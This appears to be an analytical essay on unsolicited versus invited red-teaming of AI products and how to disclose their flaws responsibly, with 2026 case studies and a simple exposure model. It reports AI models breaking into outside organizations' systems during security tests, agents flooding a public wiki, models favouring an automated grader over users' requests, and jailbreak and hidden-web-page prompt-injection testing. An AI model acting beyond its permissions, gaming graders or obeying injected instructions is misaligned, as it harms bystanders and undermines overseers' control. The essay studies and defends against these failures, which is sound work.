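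### When invited tests do damage

Deep access also makes invited tests more dangerous. In May 2026, models being tested at Irregular, a security firm that several developers use, broke into the systems of real organizations. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular about the setup, which gave the models live internet access although their instructions described a simulation. One of OpenAI's models broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company in the test. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems, and Meta's model broke into a third party's service.

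The public heard about these events as if they were separate. Irregular told the developers about them in late July, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its case at the end of that month and OpenAI on August 4. Google confirmed its own only on September 18, at least 110 days after the break-ins. Unsolicited testers usually agree to keep a weakness confidential for only 90 days. Irregular then confirmed that all four companies had described the same issue.

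The delay affected how people understood the problem. Four models escaping from four companies would suggest that developers were losing control of their systems, whereas one badly configured test at a shared supplier is mostly a failure of supplier management. The models did still break into real systems. Relying on a few invited testers creates this risk, because one tester's mistake can affect several developers at once.

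In July, models also acted against outsiders during cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute counted 19 attempts to compromise real people or organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the attempts came from a few connected behaviors rather than 19 independent failures. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, turned off the filters meant to stop cyberattacks, and not told the models to stay offline. Its researchers weren't sure when, or whether, the models understood that their actions were real.

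The institute worked with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove what the models had left there and notify the affected users. It is now restricting internet access during tests and adding monitoring that should block harmful actions as they happen. OpenAI and Irregular are writing guidance on how to contain models under test. The accident prompted these changes, which would affect testers' practice as well as developers'.

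OpenAI (2026) pointed out that such tests sometimes lower safeguards on purpose to measure what a model can do, and don't show how released products ordinarily behave. This is a fair defense of the products, but it is less reassuring about the tests, because an attack on someone's systems is no less harmful when the model is in an unusual configuration. Someone testing a chatbot through an ordinary account usually has the product's safeguards running, which makes this kind of accident less likely.

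### What outsiders add

Invited red teams are small compared with the public. A team of 100 people who hold 200 conversations each has about an 18% chance (1 − e^(−0.2)) of seeing a failure that occurs in one conversation in 100,000. A product with ten million conversations a day would produce that failure about 100 times daily. Most of the users affected wouldn't recognize or report it, but one report is enough to reveal it.

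Invited and unsolicited tests also differ in subject. Invited tests can cover more than weapons and hacking, since OpenAI's list of possible red-team topics includes elections, medicine and bias. But a developer is unlikely to pay for a study that ranks its chatbot below a rival's on voting deadlines just before an election, or one that collects evidence for artists who might sue it. Outsiders have done both, ranking Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT on voting deadlines and collecting evidence about Midjourney.

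Outsiders can also check whether a product is as safe as it appeared in invited tests. OpenAI had external red teams examine GPT-4, but some of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues later collected online worked on it. OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with government testers for at least several months before GAO's covert test, but GAO still obtained attack plans from their products.

Unsolicited tests can show that these weaknesses remained after the invited tests ended, which is what matters to users. Outsiders can't tell whether the invited testers missed them, because the results of the invited tests are confidential. A red team might have found and reported a jailbreak, and the developer might have released the model anyway.

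The strongest case of outsiders revealing something that invited testing had not involves OpenAI's agents and DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in ten years. Four researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there by OpenAI's agents and reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. They published on September 4, 2026. The next day OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

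The researchers investigated what agents had left on a public website, which isn't a test of a released product in the usual sense. OpenAI's leaders already knew the basic facts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that, according to Reuters, they had known about the incident for weeks, so the most likely reason for the company's sudden openness is publicity rather than new information. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but agents filling up an old wiki didn't clearly count as either. If the researchers hadn't published, OpenAI might have had no clear duty to tell anyone.

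An assessor with a confidentiality agreement might have known about the wiki and been unable to say so. The researchers, however, could see only what the agents had written in public and could not search training records for the cause. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that, as training went on, models could increasingly favor whatever the automated grader rewarded over what users asked for. Finding such a pattern requires comparing the same model at different points in its training, and only the developer can provide those versions.

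The two kinds of testing can't easily replace each other. Invited testers can explain why a problem happened and catch it before release, while unsolicited testers can make it public and confirm that the product people use has changed.

### Does outside pressure lead developers to invite testers?

The order of events in 2026 suggests that unsolicited testing might help bring about invited testing. The Hugging Face attack became public by the start of August, and the wiki report came out on September 4. Altman promised employee-like access on September 12, and the companies signed the White House accord on September 29. The first embedded assessors arrived in October.

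NPR notes that Altman's promise followed the news of the Hugging Face attack, but that doesn't show that the attack prompted it. NPR also mentions another likely influence, Anthropic's earlier statement that it would set up such a program. Mowshowitz treats this as the reason, describing Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's. If he is right, competition between companies would explain OpenAI's decision but not Anthropic's. Anthropic says it wants public accountability for decisions whose details it can't fully publish. It had also just disclosed that its own model had reached real systems during a test, so it too had a reason to reassure people.

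None of these sources quotes a developer saying that unsolicited testing led it to invite testers. The Hugging Face attack, an actual incident, and the White House accord, a case of political pressure, were both outside pressure in a broad sense, but neither was a test by uninvited researchers. The closest example is the wiki report, which came eight days before Altman's promise, but no source connects the two. OpenAI responded directly to that report by promising a disclosure framework.

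Developers also invited testers long before any of this. OpenAI was using external red teams in 2022, and in 2023 it was one of several companies that agreed to let independent experts check their models for biological and cybersecurity risks. Ahmad and colleagues list public trust among the benefits of red teaming, which implies that developers care what outsiders think, but wanting to be trusted is different from giving in to a particular critic.

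OpenAI's first round of new assessments concentrates on how models behave during training and internal use, which is when Apollo says the Hugging Face attack originated. It doesn't cover wrong voting information or copied artwork, which unsolicited testers had exposed in products. So if pressure did shape these invitations, it probably came more from serious incidents, rivals and the government than from ordinary tests of chatbots. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI published the four areas it wanted assessors to work on, along with a principle that they should give developers time to fix problems before publication. Unsolicited testers can also examine problems outside those areas.

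## When does testing, or publishing its results, do harm?

Unsolicited testers decide on their own how far to go and what to publish, and a poor decision can hurt people who never agreed to take part. It can help attackers before a fix exists, or disrupt live systems and interfere with other people's data. It can also give the people who fix flaws more reports than they can handle, or push developers towards narrow fixes and needless refusals.

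The most debated harm is that publishing a weakness can help attackers. How much it helps them depends on how soon they would have found the weakness anyway and whether the developer repairs it.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose a tester finds a weakness in an AI email assistant that its maker will run for another T years. Attackers find the weakness on their own at a constant rate of h a year, so the chance that they know it after s years is 1 − e^(−hs). Adding up that chance over time gives the expected exposure up to time t, which is how long attackers know of an unrepaired weakness on average:

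E(t) = t − (1 − e^(−ht))/h

If the tester tells nobody, the expected exposure is E(T). If the tester reports the weakness privately, the developer repairs it after d years with probability f. A repair prevents the exposure between d and T, which is D = E(T) − E(d), so a private report prevents an average of fD years of exposure.

Suppose the tester also publishes the method at time d. This does no further harm if the developer has already fixed the weakness. If it hasn't, every attacker can use the weakness for the remaining T − d years. Compared with silence, publishing therefore saves D − (1 − f)(T − d) years, which can be negative.

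If an assistant runs for one year and a repair takes three months (T = 1, d = 0.25), then h = 0.2 gives attackers an 18% chance of finding the weakness within the year, and publishing is better than silence only if the chance of repair exceeds about 88%. With h = 2, attackers have an 86% chance, and publishing is better if the chance of repair exceeds about 31%.

In this model, publishing the method informs more attackers, so it can be better than a private report only if it makes repair more likely. For example, the developer might repair 40% of the weaknesses that testers report privately, but 80% of those it knows they will publish.

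| What the tester does | Chance of repair | Expected exposure if attackers are slow (h = 0.2) | Expected exposure if attackers are fast (h = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | None | 34 days | 207 days |
| Reports privately | 40% | 21 days | 132 days |
| Reports, then publishes the method | 80% | 57 days | 74 days |
| Reports, then publishes the finding without the method | 80% | 12 days | 64 days |

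If attackers would find the weakness quickly on their own, publishing the method reduces exposure by 0.36 years, compared with 0.21 for a private report. If they would find it slowly, a private report reduces exposure by 0.04 years but publishing increases it by 0.06, so publishing does net harm even though it doubles the chance of repair. The two options have the same effect on exposure when attackers would need about 18 months on average to find the weakness themselves.

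The last row assumes that news of a weakness helps attackers find it twice as fast without telling them how it works, and that the publicity puts as much pressure on the developer as publishing the method would. If withholding the method cut the chance of repair to 60%, the exposure would be 22 days with slow attackers, which is no better than with a private report, and 108 days with fast ones, which is worse than with publishing the method.

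All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured h or f for AI products. Estimates of rediscovery from ordinary software correspond to an h between about 0.06 and 0.22, but h may well be much higher for simple weaknesses in popular chatbots. The model also treats attackers as a single group, counts days rather than victims, and assumes a repair is complete and reaches everyone at once. It leaves out what users can do to protect themselves. A company that reads about the weakness could disconnect the assistant from its mailbox, which would count in favor of publishing.

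### Does publicity speed repairs, or attacks?

The evidence that publicity speeds repairs comes from ordinary software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, 2010) studied flaws from the early 2000s and found that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. An increase of that size would turn a 40% chance of repair into about 72%, so the 80% in the model is a little too high.

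Publicity also attracts attackers, and so can a patch. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that attacks spiked when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw. A patch shows attackers which code has changed, and they can then target anyone who hasn't installed it. Even a perfectly coordinated disclosure can therefore do harm.

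*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November review of AI and vulnerability research, provides more recent figures. It examined the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to make a repair. Among flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Medians just under the limit suggest that the deadline determines how long vendors take, though the program has no comparison group without a deadline. Google's Chrome browser team fixed outsiders' reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, so some vendors can work much faster.

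Lbath and colleagues also measured how soon attacks follow disclosure, using the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers have exploited. For flaws listed within 90 days of their public record appearing, the median delay was between two and five days each year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed between 24% and 30% of each year's entries on or before the day the record appeared. There was no trend, even though AI became far better at finding flaws over that period.

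These figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited soon after publication. Most flaws never make the catalog, so the figures don't mean that a typical publication leads to an attack within a week. The security firm Mandiant instead measured the mean time from a patch to the first observed attack, which fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. For 2025 it estimated minus 7 days, meaning that the first attack came before the patch on average. In demonstrations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has built working attacks on browser components from public patches within hours. Attackers don't yet seem to do this at scale, but a tester shouldn't count on users having weeks to install a patch.

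A developer that runs its own chatbot can protect every user immediately with one update. The spike in attacks after a patch should therefore be smaller for ChatGPT than for a web server or a model that people have downloaded.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind a large share of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers were preparing patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that allowed a stranger to run code on a web server without logging in. According to The Next Web, security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. The details were due to be released with the patches but leaked a day early (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The patches came out on October 21, and website owners around the world rushed to install them. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner,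 2026) gives a timeline.

Attacks may have begun before the patches were released. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that a network of decoy servers received the first request resembling an attack about 16 hours before the patches. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, three days before the reported leak. If those were real attacks, someone already knew about the flaws, and secrecy was protecting fewer websites than the maintainers thought. But the attempts could also have come from researchers checking their own work, or word could have spread privately before the public leak.

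Reports also differ on how widespread the attacks were. Arghire describes mass activity soon after the patches, while the title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* suggests the opposite. The two may refer to different things, since many attempts can produce few break-ins. OffSeq's decoys, which could not be broken into, recorded attempts from only nine addresses in the first 48 hours. Even so, by October 28 attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026).

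It is hard to say how much of this the leak caused. The patches would have shown attackers where to look a day later anyway, so the leak probably added only that one day and the confusion that followed.

The case also shows the harm secrecy can do. PHP's maintainers had known about the bug for two years, according to a post-mortem reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). They faced no public pressure during that time and did not fix it. A tester who had set a 90-day deadline in 2024 might have got the bug fixed long before anyone could leak it.

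### Live systems and other people's data

Testing a chatbot through an ordinary account is very unlikely to hurt other people. For example, in *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran 15 automated conversations with three leading models and kept the harmful answers in secured logs, where nobody acted on them.

The risk grows when a product can act or when it reads material that other people also use. A tester might plant a hidden instruction on a public web page to see whether shopping assistants obey it. If a stranger's assistant reads the page and places an order the stranger didn't want, the test has become an attack. The tester could learn the same thing by using a page that only their own assistant visits.

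There is little evidence of unsolicited AI testers harming bystanders. Cathedral's agents did reach customers' contact details at Anthropic, but the worst known accidents happened in invited tests. Harm could be more common than the evidence suggests, because a tester who breaks something has good reason not to report it.

Developers' rules try to keep testers away from other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the company has since replaced with a bounty, left account takeovers out of scope, including attempts to guess the passwords to other people's accounts. Anthropic also limits its own testing. Its *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* rules cover flaws it finds in open-source software, which anyone can run on their own computer, and in closed software only where it is authorized to do the research.

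Unsolicited testers of ChatGPT or Claude can't meet that standard, since they have neither a private copy nor permission. They can get close by attacking only accounts they own and filling them with invented data, as Wu and colleagues did with email assistants. Where that isn't possible, such as when a hospital's assistant is connected only to real patients' records, a tester should ask the hospital for permission first.

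### Too many reports

Even a wrong report takes time to read, and AI has made reports easy to write. Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 public records of software flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. In 2026, 70% of the credits in these records went to first-time finders, who may know little about how to write a useful report.

The clearest case of overload is in open-source software, where Anthropic is the outsider sending the reports. Its Project Glasswing has used Claude since April 2026 to look for flaws in widely used programs, many of which depend on a few volunteers. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger as of November 2. Maintainers had received reports of another 4,866, according to *Anthropic's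 Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

Anthropic's dashboard for the same day shows a higher share of reported flaws patched, 629 of 5,087, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the dashboard counts every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only flaws labelled "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its products. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it sells Claude.

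Both figures are probably worse than the eventual result will be. The ledger grew from 2,736 public entries on September 8 to 7,349 on November 2, so many of the reports were less than two months old, and vendors often need three months or more.

How a finder sends reports may matter as much as how many there are. Lbath and colleagues compared several programs:

| Program | How maintainers got the reports | Share fixed |
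|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service | Through a tool built into the project's own workflow | 71% within 90 days |
| Google's Big Sleep | A small, curated set | 94% of 87 |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 25% of 1,871 |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 5% of 3,216 |

The programs differ in the age and severity of the flaws they report and in how many of their reports are correct, so the method of delivery can't explain the whole gap. Still, maintainers can plausibly do more with reports that someone has already checked. Cornelißen's own small project confirms each flaw and attaches proof before reporting it, and by the project's count, maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

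Good reports can overwhelm people too. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used data transfer program. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, describes closing curl's bug bounty in February because of junk reports, many written by AI. Quality recovered in March, and about 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, roughly the share before AI tools arrived. But reports came in at twice the 2025 rate, and by late October curl was receiving about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

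A team that can handle eight reports a day but receives ten will have a backlog of 60 after a month, and any report in it could describe a critical flaw. A tester who submits too many reports therefore delays repairs to the flaws that others have reported. In the model with fast attackers, the benefit of a private report falls from 75 days to 56 if repairs take six months instead of three.

Stenberg's team responded by changing how curl handles reports. Since October 26, it has dealt with those of low and medium severity in public and kept only the more serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, and that working in the open lets anyone help assess and fix a flaw. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, urges other projects to do something similar. This seems sensible,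 because exposing a minor flaw does too little harm to justify the work of keeping it secret for months. The main risk is that someone misjudges a flaw's severity, or that an attacker combines several minor ones.

Anthropic responded by letting projects ask for scans. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company's staff and partners had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws. Maintainers who want every report can now get them unreviewed, but they have to check them themselves. VulnCheck found that of 34 such reports curl had made public, the project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

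All this evidence comes from ordinary software. OpenAI and Google can hire more people to read reports, or have models sort them, so the volunteers' problem applies more to small companies that build on someone else's model. But automated methods can write a new jailbreak for every question, which could produce more reports than any company can read. An engineer would learn nearly as much from five good examples and a success rate as from a thousand examples of the same kind.

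### Narrow fixes and needless refusals

A published test gives a developer a target, and the easiest way to meet it may not make anyone safer. Early retests of language models found this problem when famous jailbreaks failed but new ones worked. Ordinary software has a similar problem. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a month after PHP's emergency patches, another flaw reopened the same route for attackers. The rushed repair may have been too narrow, although a careful team might also have missed the second flaw.

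A developer can also overcorrect by making a model refuse anything that resembles an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) may show signs of this. MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, put 264 hazardous requests to eight downloadable models, first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11% to 19% overall, but three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers to the rewritten requests than to the plain ones.

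Those three models may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the automated judges may have made mistakes. But Maple and colleagues also suggest that some developers may train models to recognize the style of a jailbreak and refuse it whatever the request. That would raise a model's score, but the model would also refuse a novelist whose harmless role-play looks like a jailbreak. The benchmark used only hazardous requests, so it can't measure how often this happens, and it is unclear whether any particular outside test has made a product more likely to refuse harmless requests.

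Testers can keep some questions private to detect a fix that works only on the published ones, and they can include harmless requests to detect needless refusals. Suppose an assistant answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and refuses 3 of 100 similar-looking harmless ones. After a repair, it answers only 5 of the harmful requests but refuses 18 of the harmless ones. A tester who publishes only the results for harmful requests rewards the company for a change that many users would hate. Publishing both sets of results makes it harder for a company to score well without a real improvement.

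### What to publish when there is no complete repair

Coordinated disclosure is designed for flaws that will eventually be repaired. Many jailbreaks and prompt injections have no complete repair, so a tester who waits 90 days before publishing one still gives attackers a working method. In the model, when the chance of repair is 10%, publishing the method adds about two months of exposure even if attackers are fast.

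In the MLCommons benchmark's guidance for such cases, Maple and colleagues recommend weighing how severe a weakness is, whether it transfers to other models, how easily attackers could use it at scale, and whether anyone can patch it. They would publish overall results, the versions tested, the broad kinds of attack and the uncertainty in the scores. They would withhold exact prompts, reusable templates and code, but let trusted reviewers examine them under controlled conditions. Because nobody can take back a published result, MLCommons judged each decision about publication by the worst realistic harm.

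How much to publish depends on more than how dangerous the subject is. For weapons of mass destruction, MLCommons expects to publish only results averaged across all the models. It had been just as wary of publishing results on the sexual exploitation of children, but child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organizations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons plans to publish those results once it can include reliable margins of error.

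Under this guidance, developers learn the general mechanism of a failure but don't see the protected test questions. This makes it harder to train a model on the test, but it may leave engineers unable to reproduce the problem. Withholding the details does less harm when the models are downloadable, as all eight were, because a developer can't repair copies that people already have. With a hosted chatbot, it would be better to give the developer some of the successful examples privately.

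Owiredu-Ashley made the more debatable choice to withhold the jailbreak prompts from the public without notifying the AI companies either. The jailbreaks had succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, involving Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Owiredu-Ashley's reasons were that these kinds of jailbreak were already widely known and involved no new technical weakness.

If attackers already know a technique, they learn nothing new from a general description of it, which is a good reason not to delay publication. It is a weaker reason for not writing to the companies, which might not have seen the exact prompts that had just worked on their products. However, there was only one conversation for each model and task, so a developer couldn't have learned from the results how often the jailbreaks work, and someone would have had another report about a familiar problem to review.

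Withholding the prompts may also have given less protection than it seems to. Owiredu-Ashley released the testing software, including the model trained to write the attacks, so someone with enough computing power could generate similar prompts. Testers deciding what to withhold should consider their tools as well as their example prompts.

GAO's covert test was closer to the last row of the exposure table, because GAO announced the failures but withheld its prompts. Without the prompts, other testers can't check whether the companies have fixed anything.

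### When testing helps and when it harms

Testing is most likely to help when testers can use only their own accounts and data, and when someone can fix what they find. If a complete fix is feasible, a private report with a firm deadline is a good default. The deadline should be shorter if attackers are already using the weakness, and a tester can reasonably extend it for a developer that has nearly finished the fix. Publishing the method before a fix makes sense mainly when attackers already have it and users could protect themselves if they knew.

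If no complete fix is expected, the public needs to know what kind of failure occurs, in which version and how often. Testers should share examples that reproduce the failure only with the developer and trusted reviewers. Testers can publish minor flaws from the start. A tester with hundreds of findings should check them, group them by kind and ask the recipient how many it can handle.

Testing does harm when it reaches strangers' data without their consent, or when it produces more reports than anyone can act on. Publishing does harm when it gives attackers a method they would probably not have found for years and the developer can't or won't fix the weakness. Testers often can't tell how soon attackers would find a weakness. In that case it is safer to withhold the method at first, because a tester can publish the details later but can't withdraw them once they are out.
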